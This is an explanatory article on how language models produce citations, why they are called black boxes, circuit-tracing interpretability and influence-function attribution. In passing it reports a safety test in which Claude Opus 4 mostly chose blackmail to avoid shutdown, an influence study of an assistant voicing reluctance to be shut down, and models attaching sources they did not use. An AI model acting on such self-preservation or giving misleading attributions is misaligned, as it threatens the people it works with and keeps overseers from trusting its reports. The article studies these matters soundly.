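# Why AI systems are called black boxes, and how far asking a model for its sources verifies an answer

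## How a language model answers, and four questions to ask of a citation

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them questions they might once have taken to a search engine or a librarian. These systems are often called black boxes because users see the question and the reply but nothing of what happens in between. A common remedy is to ask for sources, since an answer with a footnote looks easier to check than one without, and often is. How far the footnote verifies the answer depends on how it got there, which in turn depends on how a model generates text.

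### One piece at a time

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (last updated in April 2025) explains training with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." An untrained model fills the gap more or less at random. After each attempt, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make the actual next word more likely. Over millions of sentences, the model becomes good at predicting the next word.

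A language model answers a question by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. It starts with the text of the question and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could follow. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. After "The capital of Uganda is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Kampala", while after "she turned" it spreads over "right", "around" and "back". Because the pick is partly random, the same question can produce different answers.

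Apart from that random pick, each prediction depends on the model's parameters, which stay fixed while it answers, and on the context, which is all the text the model is processing at that moment. The context includes the company's instructions, the question, the answer so far, and any documents that a person or a program has supplied.

According to OpenAI, training leaves behind only adjusted numbers, and its models do not "store or retain copies" of the text they learned from. This is a company's description of its own product, on a page that also defends its handling of personal data, so it calls for some caution. But it follows from the models' design that the numbers have no labels recording which pages shaped them. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives the size of the company's datasets as trillions of tokens. The fact that Kampala is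 Uganda's capital presumably appears in a great many of the documents in those datasets, and each one will have slightly adjusted the same parameters.

### What a citation is made of

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Uganda, with a source, and the context holds no documents. The model answers from what is loosely called memory, without looking anything up. It generates "Kampala", then generates a citation in the same way, with the kind of surname that tends to appear in such references, a title that fits the topic, and a year. The citation may match a real book, especially a famous one that the training text mentions often, or it may match nothing.

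With retrieval, a search fetches documents and places them in the model's context before or while it answers. According to Google's guide to search grounding for Gemini developers, the model first works out whether a search could improve the answer. If so, it writes one or more queries, the search engine runs them, and the model composes its answer from the results. In the guide's example, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament and the query is "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The answer includes annotations that link parts of the text to web addresses. Characters 0 to 56, about Spain beating England, link to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence, about Spain's record fourth title, links to UEFA.

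An assistant with web access can still answer from memory. In OpenAI's standard set-up for developers, the model may or may not search, depending on the question. When it does search, it often consults more pages than it cites.

When a model cites a retrieved document, it writes a short marker. OpenAI's guide to citation formatting tells developers to give each document an identifier, such as turn0file0, and to instruct the model to write that identifier between special characters after the sentence it belongs to. Software then replaces the marker with the link that the user sees. The model predicts the marker just as it predicts the rest of its text. OpenAI's sample instructions include the line "Never invent source IDs", which suggests that models can invent them. The software can reject a marker that matches none of the documents it supplied, but it has no such list for checking a book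 title that the model writes from memory.

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for the equivalent feature in Claude, gives a toy example using a two-sentence document about green grass and blue sky. Software cuts the document into sentences, the model writes its citations in a standard format, and software turns each one into a quotation and a position. The word "green" in the answer comes with the quotation "The grass is green." and its position, characters 0 to 20. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents". This is useful, but it guarantees only that the link leads to a real passage in a real document, not that the passage supports the sentence before the link.

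In some systems, the model writes the whole answer first and a later search finds pages to go with it, as *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual technical name for answering with fetched documents. A link added this way looks like any other on the screen, but the page cannot have contributed to the answer because the system fetched it after the model had finished writing.

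Many current models also write reasoning text, or chain of thought, before the final answer. OpenAI says its purpose is to help the model plan, use tools and inspect alternatives. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote on his blog in August 2026 that such traces "really are just text". Users may never see them in full, and Anthropic displays at most a summary.

Deep research agents retrieve information in many steps. In *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google describes a system that makes a plan, searches and reads repeatedly for several minutes, and then writes a detailed report with citations.

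### Four questions and one capital

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, use a prompt that is about as simple as a citation can get. The context holds one document, which consists of the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The question asks for the capital of Uganda. The instructions tell the model to put "[1]" after anything it takes from the document, and to answer from its own knowledge, without a citation, if the document is irrelevant.

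Say the model answers that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, followed by "[1]". There are four things one might want to know about that little marker:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it support the claim? That is, could someone who reads the source conclude the claim from it?
- Did the model use it to produce the claim?
- Is the source itself right?

If all goes well, the answer to all four questions is yes. But any of the answers can be no, and mostly one can be no while the others are yes. The cases below are invented, and each differs as little as possible from the one before.

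The first question is whether the cited source exists. If the model is asked for a reference without being given the document, it might write that Kampala is the capital and cite Okello and Hartwell, *Capital Cities of the Great Lakes Region*, 1987, a book made up for this example. The answer would be true even though the citation is false. An invented book also fails the other three questions, because it can't support a claim, can't have informed the model, and has no contents to be right or wrong. Wallat and colleagues consider invented references relatively easy to spot, and searching a library catalogue is usually enough to check whether a book exists.

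Suppose the model is instead given a document that says "Kampala is the largest city in Uganda." It takes the name from the document, writes that Kampala is the capital, and adds the citation "[1]". The document is accurate and the model did use it, but the document doesn't support the claim, because a country's largest city isn't always its capital. Istanbul is the largest city in Turkey, for example, but the capital is Ankara. A reader who only checks that the document mentions Kampala will probably not notice the problem. Wallat and colleagues give a more obvious example, in which a model claims that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page about Berlin's nightlife, which has only the city's name in common with the claim.

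The original document, which gives Kampala as the capital, can also illustrate the question of use. Because the fact is so well known, the model could easily produce the answer from its parameters alone, then attach "[1]" because the document happens to agree. The source would be real and correct, and it would support the claim, but it would have had no effect on the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The output is identical to what the model would produce if it had used the document, so even a careful reader can't distinguish the two cases by comparing the answer with the page.

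Wallat and colleagues suggest testing whether the model used the document by changing the relevant information in it and asking again. For example, "Kampala" could be replaced with "Jinja", another Ugandan city. If the model now answers "Jinja", it used the document. If it still answers "Kampala", the result is harder to interpret. The document may never have mattered, or it may have mattered the first time, with the model relying on its training only once the document conflicted with it. Wallat and colleagues allow for this second possibility. On their account, a citation is faithful only if changing the document either changes the answer or makes the model reach the same answer by another route. Van Dort and Heuss draw the stronger conclusion that inputs and outputs alone can't settle the question, and that one has to examine the computation inside the model.

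The last question is whether the source is accurate. Suppose the document is a handbook from the 1950s, when the British governed Uganda from Entebbe, and it names Entebbe as the capital. The model reads it, answers "Entebbe" and adds "[1]". The handbook exists, it supports the claim, and the model took the claim from it. But the answer is wrong, because Kampala has been the capital since independence in 1962. The claim had to change for this example because a source that supports a true claim can't be wrong on that point.

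This also means that a person who only wants to know the capital of Uganda can skip the question of whether the model used the source. If a source exists, supports the claim and is right, the claim is true however the model arrived at it. Wallat and colleagues argue that use matters in law and medicine, where the documents are long and difficult and a reader may be unable to judge whether they support the answer. Such a reader would like some assurance that the model worked from the document. That is reasonable, but use is a poor substitute for support, because a model can use a page and still claim more than it says, as in the largest-city case.

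Arguably, a better reason is that where a model gets its answer affects what it will say later. If Uganda moved its government to another city and every page in the search index were updated, a model that takes its answers from the pages would name the new city, while a model that answers from memory and then adds links would still write "Kampala", and might well still attach links. Before the move, a reader could not have distinguished the two models by their answers.

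### Evidence and cause

People often blur this distinction in their own work. A writer who learned at school that Kampala is the capital of Uganda might cite an atlas when an editor asks for a reference. This isn't dishonest, because the atlas is good evidence for the claim even though the writer didn't learn it there.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, give the two relations separate names because researchers in different fields were using the word "attribution" for both. A corroborative source is evidence for a claim. A reader can identify one by comparing the document's content with the claim. The document may contain the same words, a paraphrase, or something from which the claim logically follows. The model need not have seen the document, in training or afterwards, and the same sources would support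 the same words if a different model had written them.

A contributive source is a cause of the model's answer, defined by what the model would have answered without it. To test whether a document contributed to model M's answer to a question x, we remove the document from the training data and train the model again from scratch. The new model, M′, gives the answer y′ = M′(x). In the version of the test that Worledge and colleagues recommend for future work, the document contributed to a claim in the original answer if y′ no longer supports that claim. In their example, the original model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the retrained model answers only "At least 3,000 kilometers", the missing document contributed. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because only the wording has changed.

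If any one encyclopedia article were deleted from the training data, the retrained model would almost certainly still answer "Kampala", because so many other documents contain the same fact. By this test no single document caused the answer, which is slightly strange, since together they surely did. The test is easier to run on a page in the context, because one can delete the page and ask again without retraining the model. But if the parameters were sufficient on their own, the answer will stay the same, and the test again won't show whether the page contributed.

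A person who asks a model "What's your source for that?" could mean either of two questions, which Van Dort and Heuss phrase as "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" They point out that the usual automated checks, which compare the finished text with the cited page, address only the first. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to believe the answer, but it is much less useful to someone who has to repair the system. Worledge and colleagues note that when a stated fact turns out to be wrong, outside evidence gives little help in correcting the model's behavior. A developer whose assistant keeps answering "Entebbe" can find many pages that give Kampala and still not know whether to remove an old handbook from the search index or look for the problem in the parameters.

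## What people mean when they call an AI system a black box

People call an AI assistant a black box both when they can't see its parts and when they can see them but can't explain its answers. The developer with the Entebbe problem has the model's parameters, the search index and every page in it, and still can't say where the wrong answer comes from. A customer using the same assistant can't say either, but has access to none of these and would learn a good deal from seeing them.

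Legge (2026) repeats the popular definition of a black box in a short explainer for Stanford's business school. The definition does not specify who finds the inside mysterious or what would help them understand it.

### From sealed boxes to neural networks

The term "black box" comes from electrical engineering. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), gave it a chapter in his 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. In the problem Ashby describes, an engineer receives a sealed box with terminals for input and output. He has to deduce what he can about the contents by applying any voltages he likes and watching what comes out. Ashby thought the problem was general, since a doctor who tests a patient with brain damage is in much the same position.

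Engineers also treat components as black boxes on purpose. Someone who builds a radio from ready-made amplifiers needs to know what an amplifier does to a signal, but not how. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of astrophysics, distinguishes deliberately ignoring detail in this way from the case where a model is too complex for anyone to understand. The radio builder can look up the amplifier's circuit diagram, but a language model has no such diagram, because training adjusted its parameters automatically and nobody planned what each should do.

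Philosophers call this condition epistemic opacity. The term comes from Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes his definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and a system may become less opaque to someone who learns more about it.

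### Secrecy, illiteracy and mismatch

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* gives three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque. A company or government may keep it secret to protect a trade advantage or to stop people from gaming it. The reader may lack the training to understand code. Machine learning adds a third reason, which remains even when the code is public and the reader is an expert. The computer optimizes a huge number of quantities at once, which is a poor match for "the demands of human-scale reasoning", as Burrell writes in a passage that Creel quotes. Training rewards a language model for good predictions, not for arranging its numbers in a way that a person could follow.

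Suppose a bank decides on small loans using a decision tree that checks whether the applicant earns more than $30,000 a year, has missed a payment in the past year, and has lived at the same address for two years. As long as the bank keeps the tree secret, the tree is a black box to applicants. Once the bank publishes it, any applicant can work out the result in a few seconds and see exactly how the tree produced it.

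Publishing a language model's parameters has a much smaller effect. Anyone with the skill and the hardware can then run the model and record every intermediate number on the way to "Kampala". But a model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce one token, or about 140 billion operations. A person doing one operation per second without a break would need more than 4,000 years to reach the first token of the answer. They would then have a probability for "Kampala" but little idea why it was high. Publication removes the secrecy around the parameters but doesn't change the mismatch. The training data also remains secret unless the developer releases it separately.

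### What "interpretable" might mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the prediction. The bank's tree meets this definition, and the language model doesn't. Lipton wrote the paper because machine learning researchers kept describing models as "interpretable" without defining the word, and he concluded that it had no agreed meaning.

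On this definition, size matters more than the type of model. A decision tree with thousands of branches is not transparent, and a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep enough tree. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks that, given the limits of human cognition, the time that counts as reasonable might vary by only several orders of magnitude, which presumably still excludes four thousand years.

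A model can also be decomposable, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The bank's tree is decomposable because each branch is a question in plain words. Simple statistical models often seem decomposable too, but Lipton warns that the meanings can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the number attached to vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also accounts for old age and weak immune systems, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get the vaccine.

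Lipton's third kind of transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, researchers can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. They had no such guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote.

Human experts have none of these properties. A doctor can offer an explanation after the fact, which Lipton calls post-hoc. Legge contrasts AI with people because people can explain their thought process when asked. Lipton is less sure, because people may decide by one process and explain by another. A radiologist might correctly call a tumor malignant and cite its ragged edge as the reason, even though something else led her to that conclusion.

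Being unable to see how a system reaches its answers matters even when the system is usually right. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the hospital records, these patients did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that made the predictions accurate. Tests on old records would not have exposed the problem, but a doctor who could see how the model used asthma in its predictions would have had good reason to object.

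### What experts with full access may not know

Creel asks what skilled people with full access to a system may still not know, leaving aside secrecy and technical illiteracy. Functional transparency, in her terms, means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

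People can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey knew which mathematical function they wanted to compute, but they found previously unnoticed coding errors when they compared two standard software packages that computed it. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code won't reveal that. Creel also discusses the risk scores that courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. Some of these rely on records of past arrests, and where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, the bias enters through the data and can be invisible in the code.

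Machine learning complicates the idea of knowing the algorithm, because it involves at least two. Developers wrote the training algorithm and know it well, but a curious user is asking how the trained network gets from a question about Uganda to "Kampala", and nobody wrote that procedure. In Creel's example of a network that classifies images, one could trace every artificial neuron's response to a picture and still not know why the network classified it correctly, or how much each neuron contributed.

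The four cases then come out as follows.

| Case | Why it is opaque | Can a person work through it? | What a skilled outsider can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company model behind an interface | Secrecy, illiteracy and mismatch | No | Very little about the code, the run or the learned algorithm |
| Model with public parameters | Illiteracy and mismatch | No | The code, and any run on the outsider's own computer, but not the learned algorithm |
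| The bank's tree, once published | It hardly is | Yes | The algorithm, the code and the run |
| Human expert | Something like mismatch | No | The expert's own explanation, which may or may not match the process |

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticize the habit of treating the second case as if it were the third. They argue that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with being able to know how it works and govern it.

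### Why the parameters are hard to read

A neural network consists of many simple units, called artificial neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron adds up signals from earlier neurons, weighted by the network's parameters, and passes on a number. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, explains that a single neuron in a language model often represents a mixture of many unrelated concepts. A reader therefore usually can't find one neuron that stands for Uganda and another for capital cities, then follow the strong connections between them. One suspected reason for the mixing is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

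A made-up network with two units shows how this can work. The pattern (1, 0), with the first unit on and the second off, stands for bridges, (0, 1) stands for rabbits, and (1, 1) stands for Tuesdays. The two units can represent three concepts, but no single unit represents Tuesdays, and someone who sees only that the first unit is on can't tell whether the text concerns a bridge or a Tuesday. The scheme works as long as bridges and rabbits rarely appear together, because a story about a rabbit on a bridge would also produce the pattern for Tuesdays.

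The connection from the first unit to a later unit is used for both bridges and Tuesdays, so its strength has no single meaning. Real models have far more units, and the units take graded values, but their parameters are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Tracing one answer

In circuit tracing, researchers try to get around this by training a second network to stand in for the layers of neurons where the concepts are tangled. The training penalizes any difference between the second network's output and that of the original layers, and also penalizes having many units active at once. Each of the new units, called features, is therefore rarely active, and often for something a person can name, such as Texas.

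The researchers draw a graph for one prompt at a time, showing which active features contributed to which others and to the next word, and leave out the minor contributions. Because the graph describes the stand-in, they test it on the original model by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a stand-in model with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favor "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore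 seems to reach "Austin" by way of Texas, but there is also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, and both routes contribute to the answer. Nobody could have learned this from the answer alone, because either route would produce the same word.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimated that each prompt took a few hours of work, even though the prompts were only tens of words long. Ameisen and colleagues also tested stand-ins running on their own. The best stand-in for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test excluded tokens that were easy for the model to predict, and including them would probably have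 raised the score.

The graphs don't explain all of the computation. Where the stand-in model fails to reproduce the original, the researchers insert "error nodes", which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. When one prompt requested malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

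The method also does not explain the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one place in the text to another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traces the choice to a feature that was active on the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. This gap matters for citations, because a model that uses a retrieved page has to move information from the page into its answer. A graph might show that the word "Kampala" in a document contributed to the answer without showing why the model used that word rather than another.

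These figures date from March 2025 and concern a lightweight model released in October 2024, so they may not hold for larger models or newer methods. Outsiders can draw the same kind of graph for popular models with public parameters, using the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which is a benefit of publishing the parameters. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. They compare the work to biology because models, like organisms, have mechanisms that nobody programmed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still describes existing approaches as giving only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

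### Is the black box a myth?

In 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column called it an "indisputable truth" that the companies building language models don't know exactly why or how the models work. It quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who considers this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Amodei's claim is probably too strong, since people brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast caused fermentation.

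Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, objects to this whole way of talking. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers know how language models work. A model associates words in a vast mathematical space and produces text that is statistically likely given the prompt and the training. (Others add that the mathematics is fully visible, at least to anyone who has the parameters.)
2. What engineers don't know is narrower, namely how training produced particular associations among all those numbers.
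3. Companies and journalists inflate this gap into a mystery about a machine's mind. In one of Anthropic's tests, 84% of Claude Opus 4's responses described blackmailing an engineer. Salvaggio's explanation is that the testers had written a scenario in which the only alternative was to accept being shut down.
4. Meanwhile, much of what shapes a model's output consists of decisions that the company made and could disclose, such as hidden instructions and the choice of training data.
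5. Talk of black boxes therefore makes the systems seem more mysterious than they are, and diverts attention from the people who made those decisions.

Someone can know every rule of the arithmetic a model performs and still not know why it gave a particular answer, as the 140 billion operations behind a single token make fairly clear. Saying that the model produces "statistically likely text" doesn't explain much either, because that description fits too many mechanisms. It applies whether the model has memorized a sentence about Dallas or completes it by first working out that Dallas is in Texas.

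Lindsey and colleagues found another example when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, were active before the model started that line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. It's hard to argue that everyone already knew how these models work when people who build them guessed wrong about something this simple.

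Salvaggio accepts that "we don't know how the neural nets process all that math", and he thinks Amodei describes that problem accurately. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models, takes a similar position. It rejects the idea that models are completely mysterious, but also considers calling them "next-token predictors" an oversimplification.

Salvaggio's argument is stronger at the fourth step, which doesn't depend on the first. A company may be unable to explain why its model wrote a sentence and still know what instructions it gave the model, what data it used, and how often the model fails its tests. Similarly, nobody fully understands how paracetamol relieves pain, but its makers still have to list the ingredients and warn about liver damage. So although the model is a black box, that is a bad reason for a company to withhold the instructions it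 gave the model.

The phrase is confusing partly because people use it in two ways. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) describes it as both a diagnosis (people don't know how the system works) and a political critique (opacity blocks public scrutiny). Salvaggio recalls that the activists who challenged black boxes years ago wanted to know, for example, what banks were using to automate loan decisions. In Burrell's terms, they were fighting secrecy, which disclosure can fix, but disclosure can't fix the mismatch that worries Amodei.

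### What the developer knows and the user doesn't

Salvaggio's best example of a company decision is a hidden instruction, written in plain English, for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. Musk had promised that Grok would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". According to Salvaggio, it turned out to be a standard language model, and its distinctive character came from the instruction to "provide truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Such system instructions can affect every answer, and unless the company publishes them, users see only the effects. Salvaggio also wants companies to disclose how they assess their training data, and how their software modifies a user's text before it reaches the model or the model's answer before it reaches the user.

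Hidden instructions can affect which sources an assistant cites, even when every citation is sound. For example, a travel company might instruct its assistant to prefer the pages of partner hotels. A customer who asks where to stay in Kampala gets three hotels, each with a link to a real page that supports what the assistant wrote about it. The customer could check every link and find nothing wrong, but still not learn why the assistant left out the other hotels.

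The developer can also log each run, including the full context, the search queries, the pages the model retrieved but didn't cite, the model version, and the complete reasoning text, of which users may get only a summary. Creel calls this run transparency, and it requires no advance in interpretability. For the assistant that keeps answering "Entebbe", the developer could check the log to see whether the old handbook was in the context. If it was, the model may or may not have used it. If nothing in the context named Entebbe, the name must have come from the parameters. The user can't check this, because they have only the answer and perhaps a link.

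Training data is harder for both the user and the developer to examine. A user may find a published summary, but a total in trillions of tokens doesn't show whether the data includes a particular handbook from the 1950s. A developer who has kept the data can search it for the handbook. Finding it would show only that the model could have learned the wrong capital from that book, or from any other document in the data that gives Entebbe as the seat of government.

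## Whether a remembered answer can be traced to training documents

A model with no documents in its context answers that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, and the user asks where it got that. Any atlas would confirm the answer, but the user may want to know which documents the model learned it from. The model's parameters don't record this. A developer could log the order in which documents were used in training, but the log would show only when each document was used, not what the model would have answered without it.

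The model can't look up the source of a remembered answer either. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes language models as often "oblivious" to the sources of their knowledge, since standard training doesn't teach them to connect a fact with the document it came from. When a user asks for a source, the model can only predict a likely reference, which may not exist.

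### Leaving one document out

Worledge and colleagues' test for a contributive source gives a yes or a no. Researchers in this field, called training-data attribution, usually want to know how much less probable the model's answer would be if a document had been left out of training. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model for every document, and some models learn from billions of documents.

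Influence functions estimate the number without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. In the form that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use, the formula is:

influence ≈ −∇log p(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(document)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter. The gradient of log p(answer) shows how quickly the logarithm of the answer's probability rises as each parameter increases. L(document) is the model's loss on the document, meaning how badly it predicts the document's words, and its gradient shows how each parameter affects that loss. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. Its inverse measures how far one document can shift the parameters,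 which is less in directions where the average loss curves more sharply. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. Dividing the result by the number of training documents gives the effect of a single copy of the document.

Suppose a tiny model has one parameter, θ, and can answer only "Kampala" or "Entebbe". It gives Kampala with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Of its ten training documents, eight name Kampala and two name Entebbe, so training ends at p = 0.8, which fits the data best. At that point:

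- the gradient of log p is 1 − p = 0.2
- the Hessian is p(1 − p) = 0.16
- the gradient of the loss on a Kampala document is −0.2

The formula gives −0.2 × (1/0.16) × (−0.2) = 0.25, and dividing by ten documents gives 0.025. So leaving out one Kampala document should lower log p by 0.025, which takes the probability from 80% to about 78.0%. This is close to the 7/9, or 77.8%, that retraining on the other nine documents gives.

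It is much worse for large changes. Adding up the influence of all eight Kampala documents suggests that the probability would still be about 65% without them, but it would fall to zero, because only the Entebbe documents would remain. Each Kampala document seems to matter little only because the other seven are still there. Influence scores don't remove this difficulty, which came up earlier with encyclopedia articles.

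The formula also assumes that training ran until the loss could fall no further, but developers of large models usually stop earlier. Grosse and colleagues therefore use their scores to approximate how the finished model would change if one document counted for more while the model stayed close to its present behavior. They don't present the scores as estimates of what retraining would do. The Hessian for a model with 52 billion parameters would also have more than 10²¹ entries, so every practical method uses a simplified version.

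### How many documents an answer draws on

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. A score of 1 on their scale means one more copy of a passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for the eight questions whose scores they plotted. For the statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, the influential passage they print for the largest model is a jumble of economics quiz questions with a score of 0.055. Another copy of it would make the answer less than 6% more likely.

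Some passages still had much more influence than others. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. But the scans covered millions of passages, so 1% is still tens of thousands. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the answers they studied came from many examples together rather than one or a handful.

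The influential passages also changed with the size of the model. When an AI assistant said it didn't want to be shut down, the top passages for a model with 810 million parameters merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind. The novel may have helped make the answer likely, but it would be hard to cite as a source because it isn't evidence for anything the assistant said.

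For simple facts, the top hundred passages often contained the information. But a passage had a noticeable influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. If the same held for Uganda, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" would have contributed very little to completing "The capital of Uganda is", even though it states the fact.

Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training data. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million training passages of a model with 8 billion parameters. They compared their influence method, TrackStar, with BM25, a standard formula that ranks search results by the keywords they share with the query. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, with at least one in its top ten for 84.5% of the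 facts, against 51.5% for TrackStar. Chang and colleagues then trained the finished model for one more step on the top passages. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the fact over two and a half times as much as BM25's did.

The passage that affects the model most is often not one that states the fact. The model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the passage ranked most influential was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. That passage may have helped the model associate the name with Ethiopia. Other results look like noise. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

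The extra training step is an imperfect test because it measures how much a finished model can still learn from a passage. If the model learned the fact from that passage much earlier in training, it may have little left to learn from it. Chang and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why passages for the most common facts scored lower than expected. They also found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as models grew larger and were trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in current models.

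### Checking the estimates by retraining

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence scores performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. One of their explanations is that a model's parameters can change without a corresponding change in what it writes. If so, a better approximation of the Hessian wouldn't be enough to fix the scores.

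In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the scores against models they had retrained. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences behind the facts the first had learned. To remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, they would cut every sentence naming both places, and sentences naming just one if that name was rare enough. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The drop was small partly because the test was multiple choice. With Warsaw gone from the data, it no longer competed with Prague as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic, and the model got that question right for the first time. Models can also guess facts from general patterns, and a filter may miss sentences that put the fact in unexpected words.

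Only 261 facts showed the hoped-for result, which was that the first model knew them and the second didn't. For these, Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten sentences with the highest influence scores. Under the most consistent method overall, 19% of these sentences named both parts of the fact and 66% named only one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." It's unclear how far this counts against the method, because a model may learn to say "Buenos Aires" partly from seeing the name often.

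Invented facts make the results easier to interpret. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model extra training on made-up functions and sorting rules, so that it could have learned the answers only from the documents they added. When one document taught each function, an influence method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When fifty documents taught each function, it found fewer than 10% of them. For the method that Grosse and colleagues used, the rate fell from 70% to 45%. This is discouraging for tracing well-known facts like Uganda's capital, which appear in far more than fifty documents.

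Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods score a document. In the toy example, the gradient was 1 − p, or 0.2. If the model had been 99% sure of Kampala, the gradient would have been 0.01. A word that the model predicts confidently therefore adds almost nothing to the document's score, even if that word states the fact. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes its contribution further. By removing the factor 1 − p and counting only each document's highest-scoring words, they raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

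The first of these changes also helped on an older set of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered the model's accuracy by 40% with the change, compared with 8% without it. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports a similar check with planted errors, such as Canada in place of Italy. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each name reduced the false answers more when attribution methods chose the examples than when simpler baselines did. So the scores find real causes, at least in small experiments with extra training, but Yu and colleagues urge caution in using them for copyright claims or for sharing out credit.

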